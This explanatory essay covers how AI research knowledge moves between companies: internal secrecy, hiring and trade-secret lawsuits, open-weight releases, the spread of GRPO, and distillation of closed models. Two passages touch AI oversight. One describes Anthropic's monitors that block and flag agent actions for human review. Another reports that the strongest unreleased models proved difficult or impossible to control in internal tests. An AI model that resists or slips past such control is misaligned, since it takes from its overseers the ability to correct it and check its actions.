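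In August 2026, about 26% of the work was at AL4, up from below 1% in February. At this level, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (collaboration between people and AI) or above, and none had reached AL5. 박정환 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary for Korean users of PyTorch, adds that about 30,000 agents were working at once on one of the company's internal platforms.

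The 26% does not measure Claude's share of Anthropic's research progress, because one decision about which method to scale up may matter more than a thousand routine code repairs. Using one Claude model to grade another's findings is also risky, because both may make the same errors about what counts as leading a task. Anthropic acknowledges that the measures are prototypes and that comparisons between developers would need common methods and independent checks. The increase from under 1% is more informative than the 26% itself, provided that Anthropic graded both months in the same way.

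Few people read the records these agents leave. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that its live monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews completed work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. The monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so a useful but unexpected experimental result could go unnoticed in the logs.

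In a blog post quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), Anthropic said it published the measurements to narrow the gap between what frontier developers and the public know, and because it regards compute as one of the easiest inputs to verify. The company has been much less open about the research itself. When the evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, the company removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other developers.

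### Need-to-know restrictions

Companies also keep some research from their own staff, usually because employees leave for competitors, talk to friends or lose control of their accounts. An intruder who takes over an account can copy only what that account can open. Mowshowitz reported that in October 2026 security testers broke into Anthropic's Slack through flaws in other companies' software.

The clearest public example is OpenAI's "information tenting", which limited access to sensitive algorithms and new products, the Financial Times reported in July 2025. While OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, staff could discuss the project in shared office space only with colleagues who had been admitted to it. OpenAI had good reason to guard o1, because the model's central method, reinforcement learning on long chains of written reasoning, was the kind of idea that a competent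 rival could copy once it knew the idea worked.

Restrictions of this kind slow research because teams may unknowingly repeat each other's failed experiments, and because fewer people can check a result for mistakes. If each reader independently has a 20% chance of spotting a flaw, three readers will catch it about half the time (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49), while twenty will catch it 99% of the time. Real colleagues are less independent, since people with the same training tend to overlook the same things, but that is a reason to show the work to people from other teams. Companies have not published estimates of either effect, so outsiders cannot tell whether the benefits of a given restriction outweigh the harm to research.

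### What insiders know that outsiders do not

*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* compares a job at a frontier developer, with access to its private information, to a crystal ball that shows what Buck Shlegeris would otherwise learn some months later. Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, would be indifferent between the two if the crystal ball showed him about 2.5 months ahead. The employees he asked gave similar answers, though he did not survey them systematically.

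Shlegeris's estimate reflects his own access to information. He talks to company researchers all the time and hears a good deal of gossip, so an outsider without his contacts would be further behind. He also counts only information that helps to make AI safe. A competitor trying to build a model would value other things, such as settings and data mixes, which he considers almost irrelevant to safety. The estimate therefore does not measure how many months a rival would need to catch up.

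He thinks the most important private information concerns alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. Employees know what problems come up in current models and how their company deals with them. Outsiders know little about how frontier developers train a model's character or combine that training with reinforcement learning for capability. Some of his acquaintances changed their views of the risk moderately after joining a company, while others say the private information made little difference.

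Knowledge of coming models has sometimes given insiders a longer lead. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. It kept o1 secret for about ten months, counting from November 2023, though word of an early version called Q* had got out by then. One commentator thinks knowledge of methods has given insiders less of an advantage, but lists exceptions. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text, before Google DeepMind published them. OpenAI's staff also learned early that simply scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not produce enormous gains.

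Companies keep some projects separate, so no employee sees everything, and employees have no special access to competitors' secrets. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee has more than half of the information that a chief executive has and a well-connected outsider lacks. Secrecy can also mislead the company keeping the secret. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning.

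His estimate is low partly because he believes companies have few important technical secrets. His main evidence is that open-weight models are not far behind. Some readers disputed this. One had the impression that companies have kept many trade secrets from the public and that much more knowledge flows between them than out to open developers. If so, open developers may be keeping up by distilling closed models, which would reproduce the abilities without revealing the methods. Another argued that open models' scores exaggerate their general ability, because their developers concentrate on coding and agentic tasks and take less care to keep test questions out of the training data. Both objections make the scores weaker evidence that open developers know what the companies know.

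One reader replied differently, arguing that someone who could read every document inside a company would still learn less than someone who could run experiments there, or at least question those who had. The reader borrowed a distinction from reinforcement learning, where a system can learn "on policy", from the consequences of its own actions, or "off policy", from a record of someone else's. A report covers only the questions its writer asked, while an experimenter who gets a surprising result can change one setting and try again that afternoon. If this is right, a leaked document helps a competitor less than its contents suggest, and a person who ran the experiments is more useful, which helps to explain why companies hire from rivals.

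Working inside a company can also narrow a researcher's view. The same reader noted that employees who believe their company already has the secret to a capability may ignore outside work on it, much as established firms have known about start-ups but dismissed them as irrelevant. Need-to-know rules make this worse because researchers outside a project may wrongly assume that colleagues on it have solved a problem.

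### Models that only their developer can use

Shlegeris expected the insiders' advantage to shrink at first, because competition was forcing companies to release models soon after finishing them. He thought it would grow again if a company used its models to speed up its own research and got far enough ahead to stop worrying about competitors. An internal-only model makes this possible because it can write code, run experiments and generate training data for its successor while rivals work with weaker tools.

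In an example from Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's development. Staff who used an early version reported that it made them four times as productive on average. In Greenblatt's formula, quadrupling labour with the same compute speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Six months of exclusive use would then yield nearly thirteen months of ordinary progress. The true gain is probably smaller, because people tend to overrate their own productivity and a competitor with a good model of its own would also be speeding up.

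For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, nine were in academia and five were elsewhere. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government action.

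The sample is small and not representative. The researchers invited 182 people, found some participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The reasons participants gave are more useful than the percentages. Twelve cited competitive advantage, since a released model would speed up rivals' research too. Ten cited limited compute, because chips that serve customers cannot run experiments. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Six mentioned security, including the risk that others would distil the model.

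The main argument on the other side was money, which ten participants raised. A start-up founder said that the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue. But a company may be able to earn money from a model without releasing it. Another participant expected developers to keep their largest model private and sell cheaper models distilled from it, so competitors would see only the weaker versions.

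By late 2026 the two leading American developers had much stronger models than the ones they sold. Mills (2026) reported this for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources. Public results support this claim, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Shlegeris wrote his assessment when the gap between internal and public models seemed to be closing, so 2.5 months is probably too low now.

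The interviewees had mostly expected companies to hold models back for commercial reasons, whereas Mills's sources described a safety problem. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest models, which had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it was responsible for how it used models itself as well as for what it released. It had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

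A company that withholds a model for safety gains the same research advantage as one that withholds it for profit, as long as its own researchers keep using it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two motives apart. Some of the people Mills describes would keep the strongest models inside the companies and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. Customers would then get some of a model's abilities, but only the developer could use all of them to build the next model.

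## How companies absorb papers, academic work and new hires

Even a company that reserves its best model for its own researchers reads outside papers and hires people from other companies. How much it learns from them depends largely on the research it already does.

### Absorptive capacity

Wesley Cohen, an economist, and Daniel Levinthal, a management scholar, gave this idea its name in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. Firms acquire most of that ability as a by-product of their own research, because people learn most easily in subjects they already know. A year earlier Cohen and Levinthal had written the argument as a formula:

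z = M + γ(θR + T)

Here z is the new technical knowledge a firm gains, M is its own research and R is its rivals' research. A share θ of the rivals' research leaks out, and T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university science. The firm can absorb a fraction γ of the leaked research and of T, and γ rises with M.

Suppose the outside pool, θR + T, is 200 units of knowledge. A firm that does 50 units of its own research and has a γ of 0.2 absorbs 40 units from the pool, for a total of 90. If doubling its research to 100 units raises γ to 0.4, it absorbs 80 units and its total rises to 180. The extra 50 units of research add 90 units of knowledge, 40 of them from other people's work. A firm that does no research has a γ close to zero and gets almost nothing from the same pool, even if every paper in it is free.

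Outside research can still replace in-house research when a company needs one particular result. After Moonshot published its corrections to the Muon optimizer, other companies no longer had to find out for themselves why Muon's advantage faded in larger models. But they could check the corrections only if they were already training large models. Over a whole research programme, in-house and outside research complement each other.

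Economists usually expect leaks to discourage research, since rivals get part of the benefit without paying for it. Cohen and Levinthal argued that leaks also encourage research, because firms need to do their own to make use of what becomes public. They also warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may soon be unable to tell which developments matter, and will then see little reason to start again. Hiring an expert does not quickly solve this, because the expert needs colleagues who know the firm's own systems. Their data came from American manufacturers, but the theory fits AI companies well, as what has happened to most published methods shows.

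### From a published paper to a company's codebase

Far more papers appear than any company can test, so researchers first discard most of them based on the size of the models in the experiments, whether the code is public, and whether the method addresses a problem the company has. Someone who remembers a similar idea failing two years earlier can save the team a week of testing.

An engineer then reproduces the published result, or skips that step and adds the method directly to the company's code. The important test is whether the method improves the company's current recipe, which is usually much better than the baseline in the paper. If it does, the team tests it on larger models.

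Many gains reported in papers disappear when a company tries them in its own code. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) put many published changes to the Transformer into one codebase at Google. Most made no meaningful difference, and the ones that helped were mostly either minor or developed in that same codebase. The researchers did not retune the settings for every variant, so some good ideas may have failed for that reason. A company without time to retune for each idea may also reject good ones.

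A poorly tuned baseline can also make a new method look better than it is. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with newer optimizers whose inventors had reported speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times. Earlier comparisons had often run AdamW with poorly chosen settings. When the Stanford team tuned every optimizer with equal care, the best new ones, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Moonshot had reported that Muon came close to doubling efficiency. A company cannot tell from the two papers how much it would gain from a new optimizer, because that depends on how well it has tuned AdamW itself.

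Other gains disappear because the company has already solved the same problem another way, or because the inventors ran many experiments and published the luckiest result. A company can also wrongly reject a method that works, for example by testing the Muon optimizer at Adam's learning rate. These mistakes are harder to notice, because nobody has a reason to look again at a method that failed its test.

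Screening methods with small tests saves a lot of compute. Suppose 10 of 100 published methods would help a frontier model. If 8 of those 10 pass a small test, along with 9 of the 90 useless ones, fewer than half of the 17 that pass are useful. If a large test uses 50 times as much compute as a small one, testing all 100 methods at large scale takes as much compute as 5,000 small tests. Screening them first and running the large test only on the 17 that pass takes as much as 950, but the company loses two useful methods. AI agents make it practical to try more papers, but they do not reduce the compute a large test needs.

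### What universities contribute

Patents offer one way to trace how science enters technology, because applicants cite papers related to their inventions. In *Knowledge flows from science to AI technology*, Lee, Hur and colleagues (2026) collected 321,683 AI-related patents filed in the United States from 2002 to 2021, more than half of them in the last five years. They matched the citations to 90,481 scientific publications. Patent examiners added only 182 of the citations, so nearly all came from the applicants. Most of the science entered through patents on AI methods and on ways to improve their performance. Technologies that link AI to other fields drew on science more selectively, for specific needs.

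These numbers show that people who patent AI inventions know the scientific literature. They are much weaker evidence of how much frontier models depend on university research. Company researchers wrote some of the cited papers, and an applicant may cite a paper without having learned anything from it. A patent also makes the invention public, so a company that wants to keep a training recipe secret will not apply for one.

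Universities' contribution depends increasingly on what researchers can discover with little compute. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that companies' models in 2021 were on average 29 times as large as academic ones. Companies' spending has since risen. In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders reported that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025. They expected the figure to reach $650 billion in 2026.

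Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, worked out how a university group could repeat the training of Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on four chips in 18 days. That takes roughly 2 × 10^21 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 operations, a level about 50,000 times as high. A university group can therefore invent a method and demonstrate it on a small model, but it can seldom test whether the gain holds at the scale where companies would use it. Mathematical work is an exception, since Amsel and colleagues could prove which coefficients were best for Muon without training a large model.

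Universities also supply the researchers who help companies absorb research, and companies are hiring them at a growing rate. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) modeled these moves statistically using nearly seven million papers. Schneier and Sanders report that, in this model, researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times as likely to move to industry in the following year as ten-year veterans with an average number of citations.

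That ratio does not measure how many people leave. If one in 2,000 average veterans leaves each year, one in 20 young stars does, but if only one in 10,000 veterans leaves, the rate for young stars is one in 100. The comparison also combines the effects of youth and citations, which makes the contrast as large as possible. It does show that companies recruit people who have just proved they can do original work and who would otherwise have spent decades training students.

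Researchers move partly for money and probably in large part for access to compute. Many also want to keep publishing. Schneier and Sanders cite research finding that companies that allow publication can hire at salaries about 20% below those of comparable jobs that forbid it, so a company that becomes more secretive has to pay higher wages.

### What a departing researcher may take

Researchers who move between companies take their tacit knowledge with them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started in 2023 with founders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, and within two years it was selling a frontier model.

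Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. Schneier and Sanders think such offers rest on a myth of the lone genius, since large teams produce most of the important results in modern science. If they are right, a researcher hired without their team is worth less than the offer, and a company gains more by hiring several colleagues together. One reader of their essay replied that a well-paid football star also plays in a team and makes the other players better. Both views fit with Cohen and Levinthal's point that an expert's value depends on the people around them.

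American law lets employees take general skills to a new job, but not trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. An engineer may use their experience in diagnosing unstable training runs or designing fair experiments, but may not take source code, private datasets or a file of settings for an unreleased model. Using those settings is unlawful even if the engineer memorised them instead of copying the file.

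Knowledge of failed experiments is harder to classify. According to its official commentary, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model law that most American states have adopted, protects expensive research showing that a process will not work. But a researcher who knows that a method failed at her old company can hardly recommend it at her new one. If she stays silent when colleagues discuss it, or suggests starting with something else, nobody can tell whether she is using a trade secret or good judgement.

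Most of the leading American AI companies are in California, where courts refuse to enforce non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a competitor after they leave. California courts have also rejected the argument that someone who takes a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge may not block a new job merely because of what the person knows. Hiring hundreds of people from one competitor is therefore legal in California, as law professor Mark Lemley explained in Stanford Law School's *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026). The hiring becomes a problem if the new hires bring confidential documents and their new employer uses them.

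British employers, including Google DeepMind, have more control over departing staff. They can write long notice periods into contracts and put a departing employee on garden leave, when the person is still paid but does no work and may not start elsewhere. British courts will also enforce a non-compete clause if it is no broader than is reasonable to protect the business. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind was using such clauses to keep some AI staff from joining competitors for six months, and some senior staff for a year.

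Garden leave matters because technical details age quickly. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six a year, or about 2.4 in six months. By the time a researcher has sat out a year, competitors may have methods that need only a sixth of the compute of the ones the researcher knows. General skill stays useful for longer, so garden leave does much more to protect the former employer's current methods than to stop the new employer from gaining a good researcher.

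### xAI against OpenAI

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its chatbot Grok to take to OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI (2025) responded to the allegations person by person.

| xAI's allegation | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|
| Li copied source code after accepting a job at OpenAI. The day before, an OpenAI recruiter had sent him a link that xAI took to be for cloud storage. | The link led to a standard recruiting page about pay and benefits, where Li could neither upload nor download files. He never joined OpenAI, sent it no code and did not mention having any. |
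| A second engineer copied source code to a personal laptop before moving to OpenAI. | By xAI's own account he deleted it while he still worked there, and xAI does not allege that OpenAI encouraged him or received anything. |
| A senior finance executive left in order to exploit xAI's confidential information for OpenAI. | He first had contact with OpenAI several weeks after leaving. Having had access to confidential information does not stop anyone from changing jobs. |

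OpenAI added that all its new employees must agree not to bring in or use confidential information from former employers. It also accused xAI of having staff discuss work through personal messaging apps on their own devices. If true, this would weaken xAI's case, because information is a trade secret only if the company takes reasonable steps to protect it.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026. xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but Lin found allegations about what OpenAI itself had done "notably absent", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026). She gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI asked for six months to investigate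 and that Lin refused because it should have investigated before suing.

The new complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI wanted secrets connected with Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025. Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June 2026, this time for good. She reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about past projects to see where they would fit, and that if this counted as encouraging theft, any employer who asked could be sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she also found xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. In July xAI filed notice of an appeal to the Ninth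 Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. Lin's rulings therefore do not establish that no secrets reached OpenAI, though they make such cases difficult to bring. To sue the new employer, a company has to allege specific facts suggesting that the rival encouraged the theft or knowingly received or used what was stolen. The best evidence is usually in the rival's own files, which the company normally sees only if its complaint survives the motion.

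If a complaint survived, the plaintiff would still have to show that a stolen file or method shaped something inside a frontier model, a difficulty that a lawyer describes in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. A model's weights do not record where its developers got their ideas. A court would have to look for traces in code, experiment logs and messages, and the defendant could answer that its staff had read about the method or discovered it themselves. The Ninth Circuit made this defense easier in July 2026. It threw out a $40 million verdict in an industrial electronics case because the trial judge had told the jury that the defendant must prove the claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*.

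Companies fare better in trade secret suits when they can point to particular documents and to what the new employer did with them. In April 2026, a federal judge in California barred a data-labelling company from using information it had allegedly obtained by interviewing and then hiring a competitor's employee (Mealey's, *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms*, 2026).

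Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, has gone further than xAI's, though it concerns consumer devices and not AI models. Apple alleges that former employees took details of product designs, manufacturing and suppliers. OpenAI has denied wanting or using them, but it agreed not to use the disputed information and to have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices, according to *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026). Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reports that Judge Edward Davila said at an October hearing that he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. Apple's lawyer told him that only "a few bad apples" among the 400 people who had moved to OpenAI were at fault.

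OpenAI countersued Apple in November. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026) describes an employee who left Apple for OpenAI and returned six months later. OpenAI alleges that he took confidential files about an unreleased device and OpenAI's plans for later ones. Apple denies having used the files. OpenAI also accuses Apple of blurring the line between work and personal accounts, then using access to those accounts to trap people who leave. A former employee whose work files still sync to a private phone may possess trade secrets unintentionally, which gives the old employer grounds to sue.

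### Does mobility speed up the field?

The case for letting researchers move freely between companies is that it spreads good methods to companies that would otherwise spend months rediscovering them, brings together people who have solved different parts of a problem, and lets researchers start new companies. The case against it is that a company will spend less on research and staff training if employees can take what they learn to a competitor the next day.

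Studies of American states that changed their non-compete laws provide some evidence that letting staff move freely between companies helps innovation but discourages employers from investing. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) found that after a typical increase in enforceability, inventors produced 16–19% fewer patents over the following ten years. *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jeffers, 2024) found that stricter enforcement led established firms in knowledge-intensive industries to invest more, while fewer new firms started up. The patent results suggest that mobility helps innovation overall, though patents are an imperfect guide to AI, where companies keep many of their methods secret.

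AI companies have invested on an enormous scale despite California's rules. But much of that money has gone into data centres and chips, which departing employees cannot take with them, so the investment is weak evidence about whether job mobility discourages research into methods. The research most exposed to departures is slow, expensive work that ends in a simple idea, such as OpenAI's reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning. Work that produces many small adjustments to a company's own code is much safer, because a person who leaves can carry only a few of them.

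Companies that cannot stop people from leaving can raise their pay or restrict what they are told. Higher pay moves money from shareholders to researchers and need not slow research. Need-to-know rules slow research, so the field may lose inside companies part of what it gains when people move between them. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that companies are also turning to lawsuits because AI has little other legal protection. Even a failed suit, like xAI's, may discourage engineers from leaving, and OpenAI accused xAI of intending that effect.

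Researchers who change jobs mostly move to companies that can match their pay and give them enough compute to use what they know. As a result, the leading developers learn from one another faster than universities and small companies can learn from them.

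## What open models and copied outputs reveal

A company that cannot hire its competitors' researchers can still study their models. If a competitor publishes a model's weights, anyone can inspect the model's internals. If it only sells access, customers can still train another model on the answers they receive. Either way, the company learns more about what the model can do than about how to build one.

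### What an open-weight release contains

An open-weight release usually includes the weights, a settings file and the code needed to run the model. An engineer can read the whole architecture from these, including the number and size of the layers and the type of attention. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares ten architectures released in January and February 2026. Outsiders could not compare the architectures of OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models in this way.

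A competitor can also study the model's behaviour much more closely than a paying customer could. It can record the activity inside the network, remove a component to see which abilities get worse, or train the model further on its own data. It can also build a product on the weights, which saves the cost of pretraining, but its engineers learn little about how to pretrain a model themselves.

A technical report may add the reasons behind the design, but some releases come without one. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 with a launch post, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). In the post, Moonshot attributes the gains to much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of types of task, and to changes in the training software that made extra compute reliably improve results. A competitor learns from this where Moonshot focused its effort, but not which tasks it used,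 how it scored them or what had been wrong with the old software.

Most releases also omit the training data, the failed runs and the infrastructure that keeps thousands of chips working together. *K2-Horizon* is an exception, with published data and logs. Data can be a company's most valuable asset, and publishing it can lead to copyright suits. Outsiders can recover only scattered passages of the training data from the weights, where the model has memorised them.

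### How GRPO spread

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, spread mainly through open publication. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang et al., February 2024) and used it to improve a small mathematics model.

The usual method at the time was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers had published in 2017. PPO trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. The answer's advantage is its actual reward minus the predicted reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

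Shao and colleagues did away with the second model. In GRPO the model answers the same question several times, and the average score of the group serves as the prediction. If G answers earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Suppose the model gives four answers, and a checking program awards 1 to the only correct one and 0 to the others. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. The advantages change with the number of correct answers.

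| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

When all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, because no answer is better than the others.

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase the average, over all tokens, of

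min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − βD

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so if ε is 0.2, making a token in a good answer more than 1.2 times as likely in one round does not increase the objective further. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

GRPO needs less memory than PPO because it keeps two large sets of weights loaded instead of three, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. But it usually needs more answers per question. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question, and their model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

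GRPO became much better known in January 2025, when DeepSeek used it to train R1, an open-weight reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1. Meta soon used it for SWE-RL, a model that repairs software. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, reports that SWE-RL solved 41% of the problems on a standard software-repair test, the best result for a medium-sized model. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) applied GRPO to the board game Go.

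Other developers changed GRPO. The French company Mistral dropped the drift penalty when it trained its Magistral models in 2025, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools in mathematics, leaves it out too. Alibaba's Qwen team found that calculating ρ separately for every token made large mixture-of-experts models unstable, so it calculated one ratio for the whole answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), from the Singaporean company Sea, showed that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and removed that step.

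The published formula was not enough to reproduce DeepSeek's results. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Trained with plain GRPO, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 30 on AIME, a mathematics competition, while DeepSeek had reported 47 with the same starting model. After the researchers made four changes, including skipping questions whose answers were all right or all wrong, the model scored 50 in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. ByteDance had the expertise and compute to find the missing pieces, and it published them, so other companies could build on them.

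### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", copying the teacher's results without the method used to achieve them. How much the student learns from each example depends on what information about the teacher is available.

If the student's developer has the teacher's weights, it can see the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised this form of distillation at Google in 2015. With p for the teacher's probabilities and s for the student's, training can minimise the following quantity at each position in a text:

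Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / s(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge.

A customer of a closed model usually sees only the text, or at most the probabilities of a few leading candidates. The student is then trained to minimise −log s(y), where y is the token the teacher wrote. Suppose the teacher, asked for the capital of Australia, gives Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 7% and everything else 3%. With full access, one example provides all of these probabilities. With text alone, it usually provides only the answer "Canberra", and the student's developer would need about 650 answers to estimate Sydney's probability to within about a percentage point.

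With unlimited samples, the two objectives produce the same student, so more data can make up for a lack of access to the full probabilities. In practice, text is often more convenient, because full probabilities are difficult to compare when the two models divide text into different tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the word "distillation" inaccurate for training on text, though most people in the industry use it for both methods.

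Text alone can transfer a great deal. DeepSeek used answers from R1 to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models, with these results:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
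| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that distillation needs only about 4 billion tokens, compared with the trillions used in pretraining. But the smallest model distilled from R1 keeps most of R1's score on MATH and less than half of its score on GPQA, which requires graduate-level scientific knowledge. A small model can store fewer facts, however many sample answers it is trained on.

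Distillation also works poorly for subjects and skills that the examples do not cover. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but remained much less accurate than ChatGPT on subjects missing from the training examples. Distilled models are also weaker at long tasks with tools, because a model trained only on successful transcripts has had little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning provides that practice, so a developer that relies on distillation for reasoning will probably still need its own practice tasks and the systems to run them.

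### Disputes over American models

In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek answered in September, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. Its researchers told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model had been trained on web pages containing text by such models, as nearly every recent model has been.

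Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese developers broke Anthropic's terms of service by collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, tool use and reasoning. None of the three had replied officially a day later, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026).

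The three cases differ greatly in scale. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens, or roughly 7,700 per exchange. At that average length, Moonshot's exchanges would total 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek's just over one billion, which is less than a third of the amount needed to distil R1. The exchanges attributed to DeepSeek could have improved a few skills but could hardly account for a frontier model. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, which it has not published.

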